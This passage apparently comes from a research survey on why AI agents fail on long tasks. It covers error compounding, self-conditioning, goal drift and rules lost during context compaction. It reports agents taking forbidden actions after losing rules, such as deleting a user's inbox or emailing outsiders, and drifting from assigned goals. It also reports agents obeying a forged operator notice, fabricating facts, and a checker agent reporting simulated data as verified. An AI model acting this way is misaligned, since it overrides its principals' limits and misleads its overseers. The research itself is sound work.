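With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.2, the agent is on course 95% of the time. With *r* = 0.01, it is on course only half the time, although it makes mistakes at the same rate. Departures last 1/*r* steps on average, which is five steps in the first case and a hundred in the second. With *r* = 0.2, the agent is as likely to be on course at step 5,000 as at step 50, whereas without recovery it would have practically no chance of staying on course for 5,000 steps.

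Suppose that one mistake in a hundred is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The agent with *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.2 has a 62% chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake for 5,000 steps, which falls to 50% at about 7,300 steps. Doubling *r* to 0.4 barely changes the 7,300 figure, but halving the share of irreversible mistakes doubles it. Over a very long run the *p*ᵗ formula applies again, with *p* now close to 1 minus the rate of irreversible mistakes. An agent that errs once every hundred steps can complete 5,000 steps half the time only if no more than about 1.5% of its mistakes are irreversible.

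Recovery depends heavily on what the agent sees, although the model treats *r* as a fixed number. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B processed a long series of records and wrote a running count with each answer. Around step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in Qwen3-8B's previous answer. In all 20 runs, Qwen3-8B kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, it returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. For this error, *r* was therefore about zero without the reminder and close to 1 with it.

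Writing out reasoning before answering can also help. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares "thinking" models, which do this, with ordinary instruction-following models. The thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but the ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test. Both results concern recovery within a single answer, so they don't give a value of *r* for an agent whose mistakes have already changed something in its environment.

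### The running sum

To find out whether the chance of a mistake stays constant, Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is easy and the model needs no plan of its own. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of a hundred common words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57.

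They tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy began near 100% and declined from turn to turn. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would also have led to a mistake in about half of the runs by turn 15.

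This decline reflects new mistakes, not old ones carried forward, because a turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The models were also nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when they did each separately, so the difficulty lay in combining the two while keeping a running total.

The decline could still have come from the conversation's growing length or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no mistakes in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as they added more mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning.

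Larger models lost much less accuracy with length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But they too became less accurate as the number of planted mistakes rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way. A long list of wrong totals makes another wrong total a more likely continuation, and a larger model may be better at picking up such a pattern.

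The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to pursue a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or removing earlier reasoning from the prompt may have made each turn more independent. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers. Merely asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

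Thinking also let models do more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning managed no more than six. If the chance of a mistake was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 additions. These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, and an agent's decisions are rarely as simple as looking up a number.

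Evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld involved something like self-conditioning. In these failures, the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier output. Agents can get stuck in loops for other reasons, so the percentages may include failures that self-conditioning didn't cause.

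### Longer inputs

A longer input can reduce accuracy even if it contains no mistakes. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking enabled, chains of small calculations in which each result fed into the next. The model attempted each chain eight times at a length of 24 steps and eight times at 48 steps, and the first 24 steps were the same in both versions. In the first experiment, which used 100 chains, the model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but in only 573 of 800 long runs.

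In a later experiment, Zhao found that most of this loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps had little effect by itself. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when they were part of a 96-step task, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that loss. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task.

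These results show that the early steps of a long task can be harder than the same steps in a short one, which undermines the assumption needed to read METR's data as evidence of a rising hazard. However, Zhao's tasks involve no tools or outside systems, so the size of the effect for agents is still unknown.

Extra text can also damage some abilities but not others. In Serval's experiment, this time without thinking, Qwen3-8B kept its count for 400 steps without a mistake in each of 20 runs. When a block of irrelevant text preceded every step, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but the model still added the two numbers in each record about as accurately as before.

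A list of the codes that had already appeared helped the model recognize duplicates, but it too made the model miscount in every run. A single error rate per step does not distinguish between these kinds of error. An engineer who adds information to prevent one kind may cause another.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the planted-mistakes test on the leading models of late 2026. Related experiments suggest that earlier mistakes still make later ones more likely, but much less so in stronger models.

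Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. On difficult competition mathematics, GPT-5 lost at most about six percentage points compared with starting from scratch, and Gemini 3 Pro at most about four. Smaller open models lost far more. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 59% to 21% after it saw one wrong solution. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect, and on an arithmetic puzzle their new solutions still resembled the wrong one in structure.

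This seems to contradict the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning, probably because the tasks differ. In the running-sum test, the models could work out a turn without consulting their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues directed models to a flawed attempt at the same problem they had to solve. An agent debugging its own program is closer to the second situation.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) supports the distinction between the effects of earlier mistakes and of length. Changing how many of a model's earlier answers were correct strongly affected the accuracy of its later answers. Length had a separate effect but was not the main cause of cascading mistakes.

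Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks where mistakes have lasting effects. An agent had to fill in the missing entries of a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan. The researchers froze 319 runs in which the agent had entered a wrong value, then edited the history and let one of the two models continue.

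After a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the right value, the model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. In another version, the experimenters rewrote the history as if the model had entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid. Performance fell from 50% to 44%. Cleaning the history should have helped if visible mistakes were the main problem, but the visible mistake was also evidence that the grid still needed fixing. The two edits differed in other ways, including who appeared to have written the correction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

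The newest models still do worse on longer sequences. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate chains of physical events in three dimensions. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score declined least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. Scores would also fall if every stage carried the same risk of error, so this result does not show that one mistake makes the next more likely.

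### Other reasons why long tasks fail

A run can get worse even if the agent stays equally accurate, because correct steps built on a wrong result produce more wrong results. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, calls these cascade errors and separates them from mistakes in remembering the history or choosing the right state of the data. The three kinds together made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's, and cascades were the most common. Forgetting was less common, which suggests the models could often find the earlier information but used the wrong version of it.

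Cascades and self-conditioning look alike in a final score, but correcting the wrong intermediate result can distinguish them. If the old mistakes stay in view, the correction ends a cascade, but a self-conditioning agent keeps making new mistakes.

Mistakes also tend to cluster. At each step, Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared the situation implied by an agent's actions with the actual situation. In customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, errors were more clustered than they would be if they were independent. But clustering does not establish self-conditioning either. The simple recovery model also produces clusters whenever *r* is small, because an agent that has gone off course stays off course for a while. Song and Cai also found that agents often kept taking valid actions after their picture of the overall task had become wrong, though in household simulations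 they usually recovered from false beliefs.

Long tasks may also be harder at every step. They tend to require more judgment, more specialized knowledge and better use of limited time, and models have probably trained on fewer of them. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests how well models choose between options in the middle of a project. Models were less accurate when the consequences of a choice were further in the future. More reasoning barely changed accuracy, by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. A model can fail this kind of test without having made any earlier mistakes, so removing errors from its history or making small errors less frequent would not help.

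All these explanations may apply to the same agent, and their relative importance probably varies from task to task. According to Chen and colleagues, one of the field's main open questions is whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs.

### Good runs and collapsed runs

If mistakes build on each other, small differences early in a run should lead to very different outcomes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that repeated runs of the same agent diverge early and that longer runs amplify the difference. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, for example, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A few runs of one task can't show how common such differences are, but an early mistake that the agent never repairs would produce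 them. The breakdowns in the 2025 Vending-Bench runs followed this pattern.

Coding agents more often fail after reaching the right code when runs are longer, though length may be a result of trouble rather than its cause. Among 914 failures caused by faulty edits, *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found this kind of collapse in 63.7% of the longest quarter of runs and 21.7% of the shortest quarter. In about a tenth of the failures, the agent wrote a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it by trying to improve it, and this form of collapse did not depend on run length.

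Agents sometimes state that something is wrong before they fail. *Strained Coherence* (2026) looks for passages in which an agent names a conflict in its own reasoning and continues anyway. In 44 runs of a Qwen model on command-line tasks, the failure rate was 47 percentage points higher in runs with such a passage than in runs without one. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant in 43 runs of a Gemma model. The passages typically appeared after more than 80% of the run was over, too late for an early warning.

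Newer evidence suggests that runs of the same task do not always split this way. *cua-speedrun* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra attempt 50 computer tasks five times each. The model succeeded fully on 42 tasks in all five runs and on six tasks in none, and its partial score was identical across the five runs on 48 of the 50. An analysis that Zhao cites found a similar tendency in METR's data, where a model's repeated runs of the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

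## How do agents lose hold of their goal and their instructions?

In terms of the specification *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), a clumsy agent pursues *G* but fails to achieve it. For example, a programming agent may write a faulty repair, an error that a more accurate model would be less likely to make. Other agents carry out each step competently but no longer follow the specification. A drifting agent has begun to pursue a different goal, while an agent that has lost a rule still pursues *G* but no longer respects *I* or *A*.

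The final result often doesn't reveal whether an agent drifted from its goal or pursued it clumsily. To tell the two apart, researchers have built simulations in which two goals require opposite actions.

### Trading stocks under pressure

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that manages a portfolio for an imaginary firm. Its standing instructions give it one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks fall into two groups, so every purchase serves one goal at the expense of the other. For 30 steps, each a trading quarter, the agent receives emails and news articles that favor the other goal, such as complaints about poor returns, but no message directly orders it to change course.

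The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invests in the right group without pressure, minus the share it invests there under pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Almost all of this drift disappeared when the agent was also told in its instructions that it had only one goal and should completely ignore the other.

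In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to its emissions goal, and to switch back to reducing emissions once the firm managed enough money. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 quarters of trading for profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 quarters, but it sometimes failed to sell a few that it already held.

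### Dilution, imitation and subgoals

As the prompt grows, an instruction makes up a smaller share of what the model reads. A ten-token rule is 1% of a 1,000-token prompt but about 0.007% of a 150,000-token prompt. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, finds that agents follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows, but tend to keep following instructions to include something in every reply. Gamage attributes this mainly to dilution, since by turn 25 a rule from turn 2 competes with 23 turns of later text. But each reply that follows a positive instruction also gives the model an example to copy, which obeying a prohibition does not. The experiment can't separate the effect of these examples on positive instructions from the effect of dilution.

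To test whether distance from the instruction alone causes drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone explains little of it. Real tool output may still weaken an instruction's effect more than meaningless filler does.

The agent's imitation of its own recent behavior seems to matter more. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the earlier actions needn't have been mistakes. Buying high-emission stocks was correct during the profit phase and became wrong only afterward. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's turns in that phase with random strings, drift scores rose with the number of turns replaced. They consider this only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The score is also ambiguous here, because an agent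 that copies the random strings buys nothing and gets the maximum score without having adopted another goal.

Long tasks also require subgoals, and an agent may keep pursuing one after it has stopped being useful. Each action still looks reasonable to someone who sees only the subgoal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps searching a topic when it already has the key information. In a team, an agent assigned to check answers may reject ones that already satisfy the task.

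### Inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025. Under pressure alone, every newer model showed practically no drift over 30 quarters. When these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A company that has a cheap model start a job and a stronger one finish it could encounter the same problem.

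In the hardest version, the newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had badly handled a 32-quarter profit-and-emissions switch. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and spent new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings, but these models may also have been pursuing the right goal and carrying it out poorly.

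The effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where models were instructed to put insured patients first but pressured to favor the sickest, most recovered fully from GPT-4o mini's drift. These experiments didn't include the leading models of late 2026.

### A rule that matters at step 2,000

Compaction can remove an instruction from the context altogether. Suppose that an agent works through a company's support queue. Its instructions at step 1 are to clear the backlog and never email customers directly, because account managers send all replies. Each step adds about 250 tokens, and the harness compacts the history whenever it reaches 160,000 tokens, at roughly steps 640, 1,270 and 1,900. The summaries might read:

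- Step 640: "Goal: clear the backlog. 210 tickets closed. Account managers have been sending the replies. Drafts are in the replies folder."
- Step 1,270: "Goal: clear the backlog. 430 tickets closed. Drafts for account managers are in the replies folder."
- Step 1,900: "Goal: clear the backlog. 650 tickets closed, 12 left. Drafts are in the replies folder."

At step 2,000 a customer needs an urgent answer, and the account manager is on leave. The agent has an email tool and the customer's address, and nothing in its context forbids using them, so it emails the customer.

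Every summary was accurate, but the first restated the prohibition as a description of how the work had been done, and the later ones kept only what helped the agent find its files.

A summarizer judged on task progress isn't rewarded for keeping the rule. Suppose it has limited space and picks the sentences that most improve the agent's chance of finishing. The location of the drafts is useful at almost every step, but the rule makes no difference until step 2,000, when it slows the work down. The rule's value for progress is therefore zero or negative, and any useful sentence will displace it. Counting closed tickets wouldn't reveal the loss, since an agent that breaks the rule closes one more ticket than an agent that follows it.

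If each summary keeps the rule with probability *q*, and nothing restores it once lost, the rule is still present after three summaries with probability *q*³. For that probability to be 90%, *q* must be about 96.5%.

### How often summaries drop rules

Current summaries of an agent's history can drop instructions that still apply. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. They found 269 instructions that still applied when the harness replaced the history with a summary. The new summaries kept 81% of them. They lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If each summary lost 37% of the prohibitions, about a quarter would remain after three summaries.

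Agents also lost rules on ProgramBench, where they must rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. The first summary lacked an average of 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth lacked 1.93, although the summarization prompt asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 rules on average, GPT-5.4's 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.51. If every rule had been equally likely to be dropped at every summary, only about 3% would have remained after ten, but 36% did. A formula that assumes equal risk is therefore too pessimistic for some agents, probably because some models usually carry a rule forward and others almost never do.

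Compacting the context earlier and more often made no measurable difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agents' ability to reread their own files. The rules, however, existed only in the context, so agents could not reread them from files once they were lost. The loss of the rules does not explain when agents started to cheat, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

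### What agents do without the rule

*Governance Decay* measures how often a lost rule leads to a violation. In this study, Chen (2026) gives an agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by unrelated work and then a request that the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call has the forbidden effect. The main experiment covers nine rules, seven models and 1,323 episodes. No agent broke a rule that was still in its full context. After one compaction, agents broke the rules in 30% of episodes, with large differences between models:

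| Model | Violations with no rule given | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |

Two models did worse after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending request look normal. But each figure comes from 27 episodes, so chance could also explain the difference.

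Compaction increased violations most for rules that only the company could have supplied. Violations of organizational policies, such as a spending limit, rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by six percentage points. A safety test that uses only rules models tend to follow anyway would miss most of the increase.

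The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. On the organizational policies, GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen's harness also limited summaries to 15 words, and raising the limit to 300 reduced violations from 28% to 7%. Repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

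Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, deliberately removed the rules from some of the agents' summaries. They simulated 1,800 runs across 16 kinds of office and technical work and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and agents always had an allowed way to finish the task. When a forbidden action was also available, agents took it in 87% of runs if the summary omitted the rules and in none if the summary kept them. The experiment shows that omitting the rules caused the violations, but it did not measure how often ordinary summaries omit them.

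An incident from February 2026 suggests the problem also occurs outside simulations. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw assistant had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then built a similar test in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterward a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 of them. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30.

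### Pinning and its limits

The most direct remedy is to keep rules out of the text that the harness summarizes. In Chen's version, constraint pinning, the harness stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to zero for all seven models, and pinning added about 47 tokens per compaction. The agents also completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the full history. Rules were equally safe in the system message, a block of instructions that many harnesses never compact. However, users usually can't edit that message, and rules may arrive during the run.

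To preserve a rule, someone or something must first recognize it. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a register, which the harness appended to the summary. The register kept more than 90% of the rules, while the ordinary summarizers in their main tests kept 17% on average. That is much lower than the 81% from real coding sessions, probably because Wang and colleagues placed unrelated rules at the start of very long histories and mostly used smaller models. The register raised accuracy on a two-choice test of compliance from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Reading the messages took up to 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. A register built only from user messages would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened during the run.

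Pinned policies are still vulnerable to forged messages. When Chen inserted a fake operator notice canceling them, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labeling the policies as impossible to override in conversation only reduced this to 10%. An agent that reads genuine and forged notices in the same stream of text can't reliably tell them apart, so Chen recommends a separate channel for the operator.

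An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson et al., 2026) tested this by keeping a rule in the system prompt while an agent completed 12 programming tasks in code whose comments argued against the rule. In one setting, the rule required GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for speed. The model complied at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. Agents mostly drifted toward security and privacy, and rarely away from them. Many engineers would prefer the agent's choice here, but anyone who can edit the code could use comments in the same way to override other instructions.

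### Restating the goal

A harness can repeat an instruction near the end of the prompt, where neither distance nor compaction affects it. In the inbox test, restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. The restated rule may have failed in those 13 sessions because some summaries had already redescribed the task as deleting emails, so the rule contradicted the agent's goal.

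Reminders take up tokens on every call that includes them, and extra text can damage other abilities, as Serval's counting experiments showed. The forceful instruction that nearly eliminated drift in the trading simulation told the agent to ignore emissions completely, but few real employers would want an agent to disregard everything except its main goal.

### Notes and fresh sessions

Progress files preserve the task better than a summary does. In November 2025, Anthropic published a harness that relied on a progress log and a feature checklist, as the company's documentation recommends. According to AI Engineer, a conference organizer, an initial agent wrote both from a broad request, such as building a copy of Slack. Each later session could then start with an empty context.

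Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it judged to be the limit of its context window, which the engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, because the same session continued with a shortened history, so the engineers had to start new sessions from written notes. This solved the problem but made the harness slower and more complicated, and each new session had only the information in the notes.

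The habit had largely gone in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic concluded that the resets had become "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, the engineers also stopped dividing the work into rounds of one feature each. They kept an agent that expands the user's request into a plan, because without it the programming agent attempted too little. The evidence for these changes comes mostly from one engineer comparing finished applications, without repeated trials. In one comparison on Opus 4.5, a harness with separate planning, programming and checking agents cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. The harness produced a playable game, while the single agent's game didn't respond to input.

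If the whole history is saved to disk, nobody has to choose what to write down. But when Salle and colleagues did this and told the agent where to find the file, no model's scores improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a research-replication test fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A complete file also does little to protect rules, because an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it.

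### When the note is wrong

Notes passed between sessions preserve errors as well as facts. If an agent marks a broken feature as finished, the next session will probably build on it, and its fresh context won't include the test output that might have exposed the mistake. Anthropic's planning agent leaves technical details out of its plans because an error in them would spread to all the work that follows.

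A pinned rule can also go out of date when circumstances change. The instruction not to delete emails until told to should lapse when the user gives permission. If a register only adds entries, the old rule stays beside the new permission, and the agent has to work out which one applies. To remove entries safely, the harness needs a record of who gave each instruction and when. Another option is to revise the memory periodically. Anthropic describes a process called "dreaming" that helps a model organize its memory and correct mistakes. But a model that rewrites its own notes is again deciding what to keep, so it can lose a rule in the same way as a summarizer.

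## Where do errors enter a run, and why does nobody act on them?

When a summary drops a rule, the agent may be unable to notice the loss. But in most of the failures that Wang and colleagues traced, the agents had evidence of the error. Their November 2026 study covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and exchange messages. For each run, the researchers examined where the error entered, whether anything contradicted it, and what could have stopped it.

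### Tracing a failure back to its source

All but seven of the runs come from Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) released with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The tasks are questions that require some research or calculation. The dataset covers two kinds of team. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs four other agents, including a web surfer and a programmer. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a group of experts for each question.

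A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each run from beginning to end and filled in 38 fields, following a written protocol. It looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, and had to cite a specific step or line for each event so that readers could check it.

In the Who&When runs, the fault entered at a median of 0.18 of the run, or around step nine of a 50-step run. The failure appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, although in one case the gap was 126 steps. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the error in their working state and used it again. The faults were of these kinds:

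| Kind of fault | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or input | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

One fabricated input was a placeholder where a Google Maps access key should have been. Fabrication accounted for 39% of the CaptainAgent failures but 7% of the Magentic-One failures, so the shares in the table depend heavily on which systems are in the sample. In ten runs, all by CaptainAgent teams, the manager passed on a garbled or different task, and the experts never received the real question.

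No person repeated the annotation. The closest thing to a human check is the dataset's own label for the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude's answer was within one step of this label in 52 of 88 runs. Overall, it was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, a plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, which the agent then acted on at the labeled step. Agreement within one step was lower on the long Magentic-One runs, at 45%.

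Other studies give mixed evidence on how far to trust a model to diagnose failures. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model sort failures into seven broad categories and compared its labels with those of experts on 40 runs. Agreement beyond chance was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, higher than the 0.61 between experts. Locating the first mistake is much harder. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best of six leading models found it in fewer than a third of runs. Wang and colleagues' labels for the kind and phase of failure are therefore probably more reliable than the position given for any single fault.

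### Early mistakes

Programming agents also tend to go wrong early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 single-agent runs on command-line tasks, using seven models from 2025 and three harnesses. Claude drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each of the 1,184 failed runs and decided the final labels. The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and its first visible sign appeared at about step 16.

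In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a repository's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

Zhao and colleagues classify 58% of the decisive errors as "epistemic", meaning the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common single cause, at 31%. Lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 33%. These categories don't exactly match Wang and colleagues' categories, but in both studies the largest group of errors came from agents that had adequate information.

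After the decisive error, the agent had a median of one step to recover. This is a hindsight judgment that marks the point after which the agent never got back on course in that run, and it doesn't prove that recovery had become impossible.

An early choice can also be wrong when nothing yet contradicts it. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions by following links through a network of facts. One strategy always took the link that looked best at each step. Another kept several promising paths open, and a third simulated where each link would lead before choosing. The first two often took links that looked good but led away from the answer, and they rarely recovered from an early error. The third did this less often and recovered more often.

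The first strategy can fail even in a simple case. Suppose link *a* scores higher than link *b*, but *a* leads nowhere and *b* leads to a reward of *M*. An agent that chooses by score alone gets nothing, however large *M* is. Looking one step further ahead is enough to avoid the mistake.

The researchers also intervened by forcing the first step, which neither annotation study did. All three strategies did equally well after a correct first step and failed after a bad one. This is good evidence that the first choice decided the outcome. But the third strategy usually recovered from its own errors, so its failure here suggests that the forced bad steps led into traps with little or no way out. The model also had a complete map of the network and a score for every link, which agents rarely have in real work.

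### Late and gradual failures

Some agents fail after doing most of the work correctly. *Coherence Collapse* examines repairs to existing software, which can be compared with a known correct solution. On two harnesses, 60% to 69% of the stronger models' failures came after the agent had edited the right functions, so finding the faulty code was usually not the problem.

Of the 914 failures with edits in the right place on one harness, 39.7% count as coherence collapse. Despite the name, this classification doesn't establish that every agent had a good solution and lost it. In 266 of the runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived in its final version, but they may all have been wrong. In the other 97, an intermediate edit resembled the correct solution, closely in 25 cases and exactly in five. Those five edits passed the full set of tests when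 the researchers resubmitted them, so in those five runs the decisive error came after the agent had solved the task.

Other failures have no decisive error. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually and human annotators found no single turning point. Wang and colleagues require a main fault for every run, so their protocol would assign a starting point even to these failures. Their median of 0.18 may therefore make failures look more sudden than they are.

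### Evidence that nobody used

Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of their 95 runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 of these runs, this evidence was already there when the error entered. In 41 of the 68, an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent responsible for checking results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. These two groups make up 60 of the 68 runs (88%), and agents acted on the evidence in only seven.

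An agent or tool flagged that something was wrong in 29 runs (31%), and in 14 more an agent only expressed doubt. A response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the false state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so a loop would return in a different form.

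These figures are weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had used the evidence to fix its error, the run might have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The protocol also leaves out errors that agents repaired, since it records one whose consequences lasted to the end of the run. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human label, the labeled step was a real error that the agents later fixed.

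Zhao and colleagues also studied successful runs, 71% of which had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Among the runs with visible signs, agents responded to at least one sign before the point of no return in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. This supports the view that using evidence matters more than receiving it. The comparison is observational, though, and an error message may be harder to interpret on a harder task.

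Agents rarely look for their mistakes unless something external prompts them. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, the agent caught its first mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84% of failed programming and command-line runs, the last step looked correct when viewed in isolation.

An outside observer may not do much better. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs and judge whether they were already beyond recovery. 82% of its flags were correct, but it caught at most 29% of the unrecoverable runs and flagged fewer than 9% of failures in advance. When it was given the task's name but not its requirements, it caught only 18%. Many errors look like ordinary work unless the reader compares them with the user's request.

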